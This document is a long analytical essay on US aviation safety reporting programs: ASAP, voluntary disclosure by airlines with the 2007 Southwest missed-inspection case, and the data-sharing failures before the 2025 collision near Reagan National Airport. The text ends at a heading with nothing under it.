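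Much of the growth came from outside the large airlines. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a shared program for charter companies and other small operators. By March 2018 the program accounted for 54 percent of active agreements, according to an FAA manager's symposium remarks reported by the aviation news outlet AIN (2018).

The number of active programs may have fallen recently. In January 2023, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2023), a notice to operators, reported more than 1,190, over 400 more than in 2025. The FAA may have changed how it counts programs, or hundreds may have closed or merged.

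The number of programs does not show how well they work, and report counts are as ambiguous here as at NASA. In 2025 the charter program received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events, fewer than the year before. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation called the decline an encouraging sign that its members' corrective actions were working, but said it would also watch for "Reporting Fatigue", meaning that people might have tired of filing reports.

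### The inspector general's audit

A fatal accident in El Paso, Texas, led to the most detailed outside review of ASAP. On January 16, 2006, two pilots ran an engine at the gate while a contract mechanic looked for an oil leak, and the mechanic was killed. The pilots reported the accident to their airline's ASAP within 24 hours, and the committee accepted the report.

An FAA inspector who was not on the committee complained that the pilots had been reckless. The FAA's member on the committee, who had once flown for the pilots' airline, gave the airline and the union a copy of the inspector's confidential complaint. The pilots received letters of warning, while FAA investigators recommended a $55,000 penalty against the airline.

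In May 2009, the Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA should exclude accidents from ASAP, as NASA's system does. It argued that ASAP exists to uncover events the authorities would otherwise miss, and that the FAA and NTSB already investigate accidents. The FAA refused, saying that people might be more candid in an ASAP report than in an interview with investigators, and that a committee could recommend fixes long before the NTSB finished its work. The office replied that aviation professionals understand their duty to be candid with a federal investigator.

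That reply is hard to reconcile with the reason ASAP exists, which is that people hold back when they fear the consequences. But the auditors had a stronger point about the El Paso case, where the committee accepted the report before the FAA knew what caused the accident or whether anyone had acted intentionally. The current circular lets a committee reopen a report if later evidence shows that it should have been excluded, but it still does not list accidents among the grounds for exclusion.

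The auditors also warned that some people saw ASAP as an "amnesty program". Five of the ten respondents to the FAA's 2005 survey said outsiders viewed it as a "get out of jail free" giveaway, as did two of twelve the following year. The auditors had better evidence from their own interviews, in which they learned that pilots at one airline objected even to the committee's requests for more information.

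Their most serious criticism concerned what happened to the information in the reports. At one airline, employees filed 310 reports in a quarter, and the FAA inspector's summary listed three safety improvements. Many of the other reports may have described the same problems or needed no fix, but the summary did not describe them. Inspectors' summaries to FAA headquarters generally included the number of reports an airline had received but not their subjects.

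The auditors also took problems that recurred quarter after quarter, including altitude deviations, as a sign that a program was ineffective. That inference is weaker, because altitude deviations are among the most common errors in aviation and a well-run program should keep receiving reports of them. They were still the most common subject in the charter program in the first half of 2025, at 16 percent of reports, according to Lynch's (2025) *ACSF: ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops*.

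Government auditors could not check how many other accident reports the committees had accepted, because the airlines held the reports under strict confidentiality rules and the FAA had no national collection of them.

### Disputes over discipline

ASAP depends on airlines and unions continuing to agree, and at several airlines they did not. Delta's pilots left their program in December 2006 and returned in January 2009 at the FAA's urging. Programs for pilots at Comair, US Airways and American, which had invented ASAP, lapsed in 2008.

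Delta sent some pilots who had filed safety reports for check rides, in which an instructor tests a pilot's flying. According to Delta's managers, the union thought the airline should leave pilots alone once they had reported, and should not even interview them. The Air Line Pilots Association told the auditors that many pilots considered any corrective action punitive, including extra training. Their suspicion was understandable, because a captain sent to the simulator after mishearing an altitude could fail a test there, even if the airline might reasonably see the session as help.

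The dispute at American was about whether the airline could punish an employee who had reported an event if it also learned of the event from another source, such as a controller who reported the captain's climb. American and its union could not agree on limits to such discipline. The FAA's current terms favor the airlines on this point.

By May 2009 US Airways had restored its pilots' program and American was restoring its own. Before the programs were restored, pilots could still report to NASA, because a dispute at one airline could not shut down its national system. But NASA could not retrain crews or rewrite an airline's checklists, so the two airlines lacked their usual way of turning pilots' reports into changes.

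### Lawsuits after the Cali and Lexington crashes

Someone suing the airline might also obtain an ASAP report. The circular tells airlines to keep safety information for at least two years so the committee can check whether its fixes worked. NASA destroys its original reports and keeps no names, which leaves much less for a plaintiff to obtain.

Two federal courts disagreed on whether airlines must hand over these reports in lawsuits. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. In the litigation that followed, a court in Florida recognized a qualified privilege for American's ASAP reports in 1997, which let the airline withhold them unless the plaintiffs showed a strong enough need.

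The second case followed the crash of Comair Flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky, on August 27, 2006. According to the NTSB's *Attempted Takeoff From Wrong Runway Comair Flight 5191*, a controller told the crew to take off from runway 22, but they lined up on runway 26 and ran off the end, and 49 people died. Families of the victims asked for Comair's ASAP reports because their lawyers wanted to show what the airline "knew or should have known" about its safety problems. The reports described at least four wrong-runway incidents, according to Ortiz's newspaper story *Judge rules on Comair reports*.

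Comair conceded that Congress had not created a privilege specifically for ASAP reports, according to Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008). It argued that the court should infer one from the law that shields certain safety information held by the FAA from public disclosure. Judge Karl Forester rejected this and Comair's other arguments in *In re Air Crash at Lexington, Kentucky, August 27, 2006* (2008), and the airline handed over the reports the following month.

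The judge's order concerned discovery, the stage at which each side must show the other its documents. Claims Journal (2008), an insurance news site, wrongly reported that the judge had allowed the reports into evidence. A judge can still keep a document from the jury after discovery, but letting the victims' lawyers read a report was already bad for the pilot who had written it.

The FAA, Southwest Airlines and a pilots' union had all filed briefs warning against disclosure. AIN (2008) reported that the Regional Airline Association said the ruling threatened the integrity of ASAP. Comair's pilots left their program that year, but the inspector general attributed this to the dispute over discipline, and the number of operators with programs has since more than tripled. Pilots may still have become more guarded in what they wrote, which the number of programs does not measure.

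The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 required the agency to review its rules on voluntary safety programs. According to a summary by House Transportation Committee Democrats (2024), the aim was to protect information that the FAA collects or obtains through these programs. This protection would not necessarily stop a court from ordering an airline to produce its own copies.

### Whether airlines should hold the reports

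NASA calls ASAP and similar programs "closed" because outsiders cannot take part. In the paper that describes United's near miss before the TWA crash, NASA argued that fear of legal and financial liability can distort a company's investigation even when employees have some immunity. A company may also suppress information that would embarrass it or help a competitor. NASA objected mainly that other airlines learn nothing unless the company shares its reports.

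NASA has an interest in this argument because it runs the national alternative to ASAP, but it also acknowledged ASAP's strengths. Through ASAP, an airline can gather details about its own operation that employees might not report in large numbers to a national system, and it can design fixes that suit that operation.

The case for ASAP is strongest when the cause of an error lies inside the airline. If the captain misheard the altitude because a company checklist required a task at the busiest point of the climb, only the airline can change the checklist. NASA would have to notice the problem and then persuade the airline to act. An ASAP committee can question the captain, look at the checklist and take a recommendation directly to the responsible department.

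The case for joint review is much weaker when the problem affects several airlines. If United had had an ASAP in 1974, an FAA inspector would have taken part in the company's review of its near miss at Dulles. That might have helped, but the 2009 audit suggests that the information could easily have gone no further than the inspector. The auditors had found a similar failure in 2007, when information about a runway incursion at Chicago O'Hare was lost because a committee had accepted the report and kept it secret.

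There is little evidence of deliberate suppression. The auditors did not show that any airline had hidden a hazard, but they could not rule this out without seeing the reports. The Lexington ruling also gave airlines a reason to put less in writing, because a record of a rejected recommendation could help a plaintiff.

Forwarding reports to NASA solves part of this problem, because the airline can fix its own procedures while NASA looks for the same hazard elsewhere. According to NASA, most airline programs in the early 2000s supported sharing their data with it. But the inspector general found that NASA did not receive every ASAP report.

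*Public Law 118–63* (2024) sets up a different arrangement for smoke and fumes, requiring the FAA to collect reports directly from airline employees. The FAA must give an airline any relevant information the airline requests, without details that would identify the reporter, and may not publish information about individual events. When taking enforcement action, the FAA may not assume that a report is accurate, but it can act on information it has validated. The provision gives reporters no immunity, perhaps because a flight attendant who smells fumes in the cabin has usually done nothing wrong.

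## Airlines that disclose their own violations: the Southwest case

An ASAP can protect a captain who misheard an altitude, but not the airline if its own procedures broke the rules. The FAA has a separate program for airlines, the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which lets a company that reports its own violation avoid a fine if it stops the violation and corrects the cause. The FAA introduced the idea in 1992 and revised it slightly in 1998, according to AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*.

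The company reports to the FAA under its own name, usually to the inspector who routinely oversees it. But the FAA keeps the disclosures from the public, under an order that Shackelford dates to August 2006.

### How a disclosure works

When Southwest Airlines disclosed a violation in March 2007, the terms were those in the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2006). The FAA would send a letter of correction instead of seeking a civil penalty if the case met five conditions:

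- The company notified the FAA immediately, ordinarily within 24 hours of finding the violation, and before the FAA learned of it in some other way.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- The violation did not cast doubt on whether the company was qualified to hold its certificate.
- The company stopped the violation at once.
- The company had or was developing a "comprehensive fix" that satisfied the FAA, including a later self-audit to check that it had worked.

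The FAA ordinarily refused this leniency to a company that came forward during an FAA inspection or in anticipation of one.

A company first contacted its principal inspector, the FAA official who oversaw the relevant part of its business. It then had ten working days to send a written report, and up to 30 days to describe the fix in full. Once satisfied with the fix, the inspector issued the letter of correction and monitored the company's progress. If the company did not do what it had promised, the FAA could withdraw the letter and reopen the case. The same inspector could accept a disclosure and later close it without a manager's approval.

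### The missed inspections

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. The FAA later issued an order, called an airworthiness directive, that required airlines to check older 737s for cracks that could cause a similar failure. The checks were due every 4,500 flights once an aircraft had made 35,000. An airline that discovers it has missed a check required by such a directive must ground the aircraft immediately.

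Southwest missed the checks on 46 aircraft. Scovel, the Department of Transportation's inspector general, reported in *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (2008) that these aircraft made 61,224 flights while overdue, over periods of up to nine months. He estimated that they carried 6 million passengers.

Bobby Boutris, an FAA inspector in the office that oversaw Southwest, had questioned the airline's tracking of directives since 2003. In February 2007 he told Southwest that he would look at aircraft records during an inspection starting on March 15. When he arrived that day, his Southwest contact was busy with a project. The contact's supervisor explained that the airline had found some overdue aircraft and was going through its records to count them. Boutris gave this account at a hearing on the case held by the House Committee on Transportation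 and Infrastructure, published as *Critical Lapses in Federal Aviation Administration Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008).

Boutris concluded that Southwest had searched its records because he was about to inspect them. If he was right, the airline disclosed the violations in anticipation of an FAA inspection, and the FAA should ordinarily have excluded the disclosure from the program.

| Date in 2007 | Event |
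|---|---|
| March 14 | Southwest discovers the missed checks, by its own account |
| March 15 | Southwest tells Boutris's supervisor that as many as 100 aircraft may be overdue |
| March 19 | Southwest formally discloses 47 overdue aircraft, later corrected to 46, and states that the violation has stopped |
| March 22 | At Chicago Midway, Boutris sees a crack under repair on one of the aircraft, which had flown the day before |
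| March 23 | Southwest says it has finished the checks |
| April 16 | An FAA review team concludes that the supervisor condoned the flights |
| November 16 | The FAA begins enforcement action against Southwest |

The violation continued after March 19. Southwest flew the affected aircraft on 1,451 more flights between notifying the FAA and March 23, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. Scovel's list of the 46 aircraft shows that 12 were checked after March 19, including one on April 27, although it does not show whether that aircraft was still flying. Some of the overdue aircraft had repeatedly landed at airports where Southwest could have checked them.

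Southwest found cracks in five aircraft, the longest recorded at four inches. Boutris put the number of aircraft at six, and testified that Southwest had cited Boeing's opinion that the flights posed no safety problem. Boeing may have been right about the immediate danger, but under a directive, neither the airline nor the manufacturer gets to decide whether the aircraft are safe to fly.

### The supervisor's role

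The supervisor, Douglas Gawadzinski, was the principal maintenance inspector for Southwest. He should have made sure the airline grounded the aircraft. Instead he encouraged it to use the disclosure program and, according to Southwest officials, gave it verbal permission to keep flying. He later told FAA investigators that he had been wrong, but had feared a grounding would have "negative consequences for the FAA."

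He also accepted a weak fix. Southwest said it had counseled its staff on reviewing directives properly and would add one employee to the group responsible. In a follow-up audit, the airline blamed "individual human error" and declared the fix effective. In early 2008 Southwest found four more aircraft that had missed the same checks. It found one of them only because Scovel's office had asked it to verify its earlier figures. From December 2006 through March 2008, Southwest disclosed eight violations of four directives, and the FAA accepted five of the disclosures.

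Boutris reported the flights to his office manager. Soon afterward the FAA removed him from his oversight duties for five months while it investigated an anonymous complaint against him. Gawadzinski had passed on the complaint, saying it came from a Southwest representative. The FAA never substantiated it. The FAA never completely relieved Gawadzinski of oversight duties, and he moved to another FAA office.

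### The hearing and the penalty

Boutris and another inspector, Douglas Peters, took their evidence to Congress, and the House committee held its hearing on April 3, 2008. The Sun Journal (2008) reported that Peters choked up while testifying. The committee's chairman, James Oberstar, called the case the most egregious lapse of safety he had seen in 23 years.

Oberstar said that Southwest had flown at least 117 aircraft in violation of the rules. That total matches the 47 aircraft in the airline's first formal disclosure plus 70 others that had missed a check of the rudder's backup hydraulic system. Southwest disclosed the rudder violation on March 20, 2007, and Gawadzinski accepted that disclosure too. According to Boutris, the airline again reported that the violation had stopped, then flew the aircraft for ten more days while it caught up on the checks.

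In March 2008 the FAA proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million, or about $167 for each of the 61,224 flights, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Oversight Hearing* (2008). Southwest settled for less in 2009. If the inspectors had kept quiet, the airline would probably have paid no fine, because the FAA had accepted its disclosure.

### A captured regulator or one bad office

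According to *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* (Stimpson, Babbitt and colleagues, 2008), FAA executives admitted serious errors but told the House committee that the problems were confined to the Southwest office. The office was unusual in that Gawadzinski and the office manager had been in conflict for years, and inspectors had split into two camps. An internal review in 2005 found one questionable disclosure but no systemic problem with how the office handled disclosures.

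Scovel's office also blamed national policy. In 2003 the FAA had announced a customer service initiative that defined its customers as the people and companies that requested its services. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership* (2008) concluded that managers had come to treat airlines, rather than passengers, as the main customer. Boutris compared this to a driver telling a police officer that the officer could not write a ticket because the driver was a customer.

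The FAA office and Southwest also had close personal ties. In 2006 an inspector who had reported to Gawadzinski left the FAA and became a manager at Southwest within two weeks. He ran the airline's disclosure program and its compliance with directives, and represented the airline in dealings with his former office.

I think one bad office is an inadequate explanation, because the officials above it knew about the trouble. In December 2005 a reviewer found five cases in which Gawadzinski had sent Southwest mild letters when he should have started enforcement, and there is no sign that the FAA acted on the finding. After the April 2007 review, the FAA took seven months to begin a case against the airline. Its inspectors were supposed to examine Southwest's system for complying with directives every five years but had not done so since 1999. Headquarters did not know that this and other inspections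 were overdue. An earlier audit of five other large airlines found that inspectors had missed 26 percent of their planned inspections.

The inspector general inferred that other FAA offices might also be accepting bad disclosures, because the FAA used the same weak controls everywhere, but he did not show that any were. A nationwide check of compliance with airworthiness directives that spring led American Airlines to ground more than 350 aircraft over the way it had secured wiring, which stranded or inconvenienced more than 250,000 passengers. The check showed that other airlines had compliance problems, but not that their inspectors had been favoring them.

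Gawadzinski broke the program's rules by accepting a disclosure of a violation that he knew was continuing. But the rules were also at fault because they let him decide alone, so the office manager did not learn how serious the case was until Boutris told him.

### What the reviews recommended

From May 1, 2008, the FAA required an office manager to approve each disclosure and to confirm that the company had completed its fix before the case closed. A senior official at the airline also had to sign the disclosure. The FAA began writing a rule that would bar inspectors who joined an airline they had overseen from representing it for two years, and it set up alerts for overdue inspections.

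These changes addressed six of the inspector general's eight recommendations. The FAA rejected a proposal to rotate supervisors periodically, because moving families was impractical and would cost $12 million a year for principal inspectors alone. It also resisted creating an independent office to investigate inspectors' safety concerns, and offered a new internal reporting system instead. The inspector general called this unacceptable because the existing internal process had failed.

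Secretary of Transportation Mary Peters had meanwhile appointed a five-member review team, led by Edward Stimpson. In September 2008, the team sided with the FAA on both points. Instead of rotation, it proposed that outside reviewers examine any airline oversight office whose managers had worked together for more than three years. It called voluntary disclosure vital and judged the existing rules sufficient, as long as the FAA obeyed them. Peters ordered the FAA to carry out all 13 of the team's recommendations, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Secretary of Transportation Mary E. Peters Announces New Steps*.

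Like Reynard, Stimpson and colleagues argued that accidents are too rare to teach enough, and they added that often only the people involved know about less serious events. This is a good argument for protecting a captain who misheard a number, but it fits the Southwest case less well, because missed checks show up in maintenance records that FAA inspectors can read, and Boutris was about to read them. The FAA has about 3,800 safety inspectors for some 7,000 commercial aircraft and thousands of repair stations, so it cannot read every record, and disclosures are still useful. But if it relies on them instead of inspections, it cannot tell what an airline has missed or left out.

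### Correction before punishment

In 2015 the FAA extended a similar approach to violations that nobody had voluntarily disclosed. Under what it now calls its Compliance Program, inspectors generally respond to an unintended violation with training, advice or better procedures. They reserve punishment mainly for reckless or deliberate conduct and for companies or people who will not cooperate.

The FAA also separated disclosures from its enforcement database. In 2007, an inspector opened an enforcement file for each disclosure and closed it with a letter of correction. Under the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), the agency takes no action on an accepted disclosure, and the company receives an email when the case closes.

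The policy may have made disclosure less attractive, since a company that keeps quiet about an honest mistake might receive only advice if the FAA finds out. Disclosure still offers more certainty, because inspectors have discretion over violations they discover themselves. But if the FAA rejects a disclosure, it can use the entire report as evidence, whereas an ASAP committee that rejects a pilot's report for recklessness passes on only basic facts about the flight. In 2023 the agency issued a notice explaining when it would take enforcement action over voluntary reports. According to AIN's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023), the FAA hoped to encourage more reports, especially from maintenance companies and smaller operators.

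It is hard to tell whether the 2015 policy has improved safety. The Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that the FAA had not evaluated whether the policy was achieving its goals. A fall in fines would not show whether it has, because the policy was meant to reduce fines whether or not airlines complied better.

The inspector general criticized the FAA's oversight of Southwest again in 2020. AVweb's *DOT: The FAA Failed On Southwest Oversight* reports that the auditors wanted proof that 88 aircraft Southwest had bought secondhand met US standards. They also wanted the people who certify such aircraft to verify maintenance records themselves rather than rely on the airline's summaries. The audit did not test the disclosure program, but the FAA had similarly relied on Southwest's word in 2007, when it closed the airline's disclosure without obtaining a list of the affected aircraft.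 It did not get the list until that November.

### Why a company is different from a pilot

The captain who climbed 600 feet too high gained nothing from the error and shared the danger with the passengers. But an airline can save money by putting off an inspection, while its passengers and crews bear the risk. If Southwest had immediately grounded the 46 aircraft, it would have had to cancel or reassign many of the flights it flew illegally. An airline that can disclose a violation, keep flying and avoid the fine has a financial reason to do so.

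Timing matters for the same reason. The captain's violation was over within a minute or so, long before any report reached NASA. A company's violation may still be going on when the company reports it, so the FAA has to make sure the violation has stopped before promising leniency.

Repeat violations are also harder to handle for airlines than for pilots. A pilot loses the NASA waiver for five years after a formal finding of violation. A similar rule for airlines would soon exclude most of the large ones, which have thousands of employees and will inevitably break some rule again. In 2012 Congress chose a narrower rule, which requires the FAA to confirm that neither an inspector nor the company has already reported a violation with the same root cause. The outcome depends heavily on how the company describes the cause. Southwest could have called each missed inspection a separate human error,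 even though the common cause was a poor system for tracking inspections.

NASA could not run this program the way it runs its own, because someone has to check that the company has fixed the problem, and that is impossible after NASA has removed the company's name and the aircraft numbers. The FAA has the access and the authority to check, but its inspectors work with the same airline for years. Requiring a second signature makes it harder for an inspector to strike a private bargain with the airline, though the manager who signs works in the same office as the inspector. In the Southwest case, inspectors exposed the bargain by going outside the agency.

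A company's immunity does not necessarily cover its employees. The current program protects a mechanic only if the mistake resulted directly from a failing in the employer's practices, the mechanic reported the mistake to the employer immediately, and the employer immediately told the FAA about both the mistake and the failing. Even then, the mechanic may receive counseling or a warning letter. The appeals court ruling in favor of the pilot Ryan Moshea, which AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* (2009) discusses, supports an individual's right to claim this protection. But the mechanic may lose it if the employer blames the mechanic alone or waits too long to tell the FAA. A mechanic who does not want to depend on the employer can also report to NASA within ten days.

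## The 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport

In the Southwest case, an FAA inspector noticed the violation and objected. Before the 2025 collision, the deadliest US air accident in more than two decades, the FAA had years of reports and radar data about the hazard but did not act on them.

On the evening of January 29, 2025, American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet, collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. A controller had asked the jet's crew to land on runway 33, and the approach to that runway crossed a charted helicopter route along the river. The helicopter's crew twice told the controller that they had the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, but were unaware of the danger. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, in an area where the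 helicopter should have been no higher than 200 feet. Even at 200 feet, a helicopter over the east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to runway 33.

### How airlines and the FAA pool data

An airline can learn of a mistake without a pilot's report. Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), airlines routinely download data from their aircraft's recorders and search it for unusual events, such as collision-avoidance alerts. If the captain who climbed 600 feet too high worked for such an airline, the climb would appear in its data whether or not the captain reported it, but the misheard number would not.

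Since 2007, a program called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) has combined data from many airlines. The FAA oversees it, and the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research company, removes identifying details and analyzes the data. Participants volunteer recorder data and their employees' ASAP reports, and the FAA adds radar data and controllers' reports. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the program had more than 250 participants in 2024, up from 42 in 2012, and had access to recorder data from more than 32 million flights.

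Participants can ask for combined results, but ASIAS does not evaluate individual events. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, said its data took three to six months to appear in the program's displays.

Controllers report through the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, which works much like ASAP. A committee of FAA managers, union representatives and safety overseers reviews each report, and the FAA cannot discipline a controller based on an accepted report. A linked program matches controllers' reports with pilots' reports of the same event. The controllers' union had agreements to share reports with 35 airlines, but none with military operators. Civilian helicopter operators around Washington were not part of the arrangement either.

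Who could see a piece of information depended on which system held it:

| Source | Contents | Who had access before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| FOQA | Data from aircraft recorders | The airline and ASIAS |
| ASAP | Airline employees' reports | The airline and ASIAS |
| Controllers' program | Controllers' voluntary reports | The FAA's air traffic branch and ASIAS |
| Mandatory reports | Events that controllers must report | The FAA's air traffic branch and ASIAS |
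| FAA near-midair-collision database | Reports from pilots and controllers | The public until 2021, then only the FAA |
| NASA's system | De-identified reports | The public |
| Automated risk screening | Encounters that software flags from radar data | The FAA's air traffic branch and ASIAS |
| Radar flight-path archive | Tracks used mainly to study efficiency | The FAA's air traffic branch |
| Army safety system | Mishaps and near misses | The Army |

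The public lost access to new entries in the near-midair-collision database because the FAA changed its software and stopped filling it.

Even the NTSB had restricted access to ASIAS. Under a 2012 agreement, it could request information only about specific US airline accidents, the program's executive board had to approve each request, and the NTSB could not publish what it received without the board's consent.

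### What the reports and radar contained

Airline pilots filed 85 ASAP reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport from February 2020 through October 2024, or about 18 a year. Other systems held additional reports, although some probably described the same events. Controllers filed about eight mandatory reports a year and two voluntary ones. NASA's public database contained 33 reports from 1988 through 2024, or about one a year.

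One of the NASA reports dates from April 2024, nine months before the collision. An airline crew approaching from the north received a collision alert about a helicopter roughly 300 feet below them. The controller had not warned them about the helicopter. The pilot suggested better separation between landing aircraft and the helicopters that flew up and down the river.

Investigators read thirteen of the NASA reports individually. Pilots and controllers had described helicopters flying too high, conflicts on the approach to runway 33, and the strain on a controller handling helicopters and airplanes at the same time. All three were present on the night of the collision.

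Radar data gave far higher counts. From October 2021 through December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. These encounters averaged about 390 a month and occurred in 1.6 percent of the airport's commercial operations. A separate FAA archive showed an average of 5.6 encounters a month in which airplanes and helicopters on two of the river routes came within 500 feet of each other.

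The archive also contained evidence that helicopters often broke the altitude limit. Over 13 months, 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the part of the route where the collision happened exceeded the limit at least once.

### Why the estimates conflicted

ASIAS gave the NTSB its first estimates soon after the collision, and later ones did not match them. The board formed a group to sort out the differences, according to its chair, Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. The main reason was that the systems measured different things:

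| Type of event | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 |
| Traffic alert in an airliner because of a helicopter | 2021 to 2024 | 111 |
| Airplane and helicopter within 1,000 feet, on two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 65.6 |
| Alert telling a crew to climb or descend because of any aircraft, within 10 nautical miles of the airport | April 2023 to March 2025 | 15.3 |
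| Airplane and helicopter within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 |
| Alert telling an airliner's crew to climb or descend because of a helicopter | 2021 to 2024 | 1.6 |
| ASAP report of a close call with a helicopter | February 2020 to October 2024 | 1.5 |

The 15,214 encounters and the 390 a month come from the same radar data. The encounters include 85 that were particularly close, within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, and these are unrelated to the 85 ASAP reports. The averages of 65.6 and 5.6 imply about 62 months of data, but the stated period covers 86, so some months are apparently missing.

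The source of the largest number, 15,214 encounters, also caused confusion. In March 2025 FlightGlobal quoted NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy as saying the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time. The final report makes clear that the count came from radar, so the FAA did not need voluntary reports to produce it.

The count of 15,214 probably includes many routine encounters, because radar cannot show whether a helicopter pilot had the airliner in sight and was legally keeping clear of it. ASAP reports, by contrast, are incomplete, because people report only some events and may never notice others.

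One common measure of collision risk could not detect the danger where the aircraft collided. It counts how often collision-avoidance systems command crews to climb or descend, but the systems do not issue these commands to an aircraft descending below 900 feet, and the helicopter route passed under the runway 33 approach at 200 feet or less. Reagan National looked safer than average by this measure, because crews near the airport received 13.9 commands per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. ASIAS had used the commands to identify some risk near bridges farther from the runways. Airliners still receive a simpler traffic alert at low altitude, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record it in their FOQA data.

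### Restricted access

Homendy's *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* presented the board's full analysis to Congress in February 2026. The board found that limited access to and use of the data had kept the FAA, the Army and the airlines from identifying the hazard.

PSA studied its own pilots' reports and its collision alerts but could not see the FAA's radar counts. It considered Reagan National one of its most complex airports, mainly because of problems on the ground, and had not identified a heightened risk of hitting a helicopter. The Army did not take part in ASIAS or request the FAA's data.

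Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures once it found out. When the Government Accountability Office studied helicopter noise around Washington in 2021, it similarly found that the FAA and the operators had no regular way to exchange information.

But limited access to data is only part of the explanation. The FAA's air traffic branch could see nearly all of the FAA's own data and much of the airlines', and its officials acknowledged at the NTSB's hearing that they had missed the warning signs.

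### No standard definition

The FAA defines a near midair collision as an incident in which a collision was possible because two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, or in which a pilot reports a collision hazard. But it had no standard for the broader category of aircraft that were too close, so analysts could not easily compare airports or tell whether a problem was growing.

Classifying an encounter as a near midair collision also requires a judgment that a collision was "possible". The FAA's screening software ranks encounters by an objective measure of risk, based on distance and closing speed, and sends the riskiest to staff, who classify them using their own judgment. The software flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that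 period. An FAA safety manager conceded that reviewers might judge the possibility of a collision differently.

### Nobody looking for the pattern

The reviewers mostly checked whether someone had broken a rule. Price told the NTSB's board that the FAA largely considered events one at a time and did not ask whether the whole system was becoming more dangerous. "The pattern was missed," she said, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. Repeated encounters in the same place could be a warning even if each one was legal.

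The FAA did not routinely combine its radar data to find such places. In 2022 it introduced a process for studying repeated risks at particular facilities, but suspended it after three months to revise it and had not restored it nationwide when the NTSB finished its report. The air traffic branch's wider monitoring did not single out Reagan National because it did not examine helicopters separately from an airport's other traffic.

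An FAA order required annual reviews of helicopter routes, which could have revealed the conflict with runway 33 without any radar analysis. The FAA could not produce records of these reviews for the Washington chart, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had done them.

Some FAA employees had found the problem anyway. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a helicopter working group. It proposed moving or removing the section of the route beside the airport, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled hearing little about why their superiors did not adopt it. The group also asked the FAA to mark dangerous "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for places on the ground.

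The controllers' warning is the clearest evidence that a lack of information was not the FAA's main problem. They had identified the location, explained the danger and proposed a fix. Radar counts might have strengthened their case, but the FAA already had those counts and was responsible for producing them.

### Fear of retaliation

A former quality control specialist at the airport's tower contacted the NTSB after retiring from the FAA in June 2025. She said that aircraft often came closer together than the rules allowed, that most of these events went unreported, and that managers discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad". She also said that she had repeatedly raised safety problems and suffered retaliation until staying at the tower became intolerable.

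Her account alone is limited evidence, since she had left the tower three years before the collision and was in conflict with its managers. But other staff told investigators they feared retaliation, and some agreed to talk only because they had retired or soon would. At the hearing, the NTSB had to separate FAA managers from their subordinates out of concern that the managers' presence was influencing the answers.

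Controllers spoke more favorably of the confidential program, saying they felt comfortable using it. They had filed 520 reports about the airport between January 2011 and August 2023. Both accounts could be accurate, because the program protects controllers who report safety problems, including their own mistakes, through its committee, but offers much less protection to an employee who openly tells a manager that the whole tower is working unsafely.

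Fear probably reduced the number of reports and made it harder for staff to press their concerns. But fear cannot explain why the FAA did not analyze the radar data it received automatically.

The Army's experience also shows that people may not report hazards even where they feel safe doing so. Investigators found that aircrews in the unit involved were generally comfortable raising concerns and did not expect punishment. Yet pilots in the brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision, and the Army's near-miss database had no entries for the area. The Army had no FOQA program for its helicopters because nobody had funded one, although Defense Department policy required it.

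### The FAA as operator and regulator

The FAA had charted the route, directed the aircraft on it and collected the data, and it was also responsible for overseeing its own work. In 2004 it created an office to supervise its air traffic branch independently, but both answer to the FAA administrator.

The FAA also set stricter requirements for sharing hazards for airlines than for its own control towers. Under its rules, an airline that identifies a hazard must notify others who could reduce the risk, but the air traffic branch's order on local hazards did not require towers to involve outside operators.

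The FAA had a practical reason to delay, as an airline does when it puts off an inspection. Slowing arrivals or restricting helicopters would have made the airport less efficient, and the air traffic branch often resisted proposals to reduce arrivals. Controllers described a habit of "making it work", which included sending some jets to runway 33 to create space between arrivals.

The FAA can order an airline to stop behaving this way. Neither NASA nor the NTSB could order the FAA to move the route, so the decision was the FAA's. It removed the section beside the airport from its charts six weeks after the collision.

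### The recommendations and the FAA's replies

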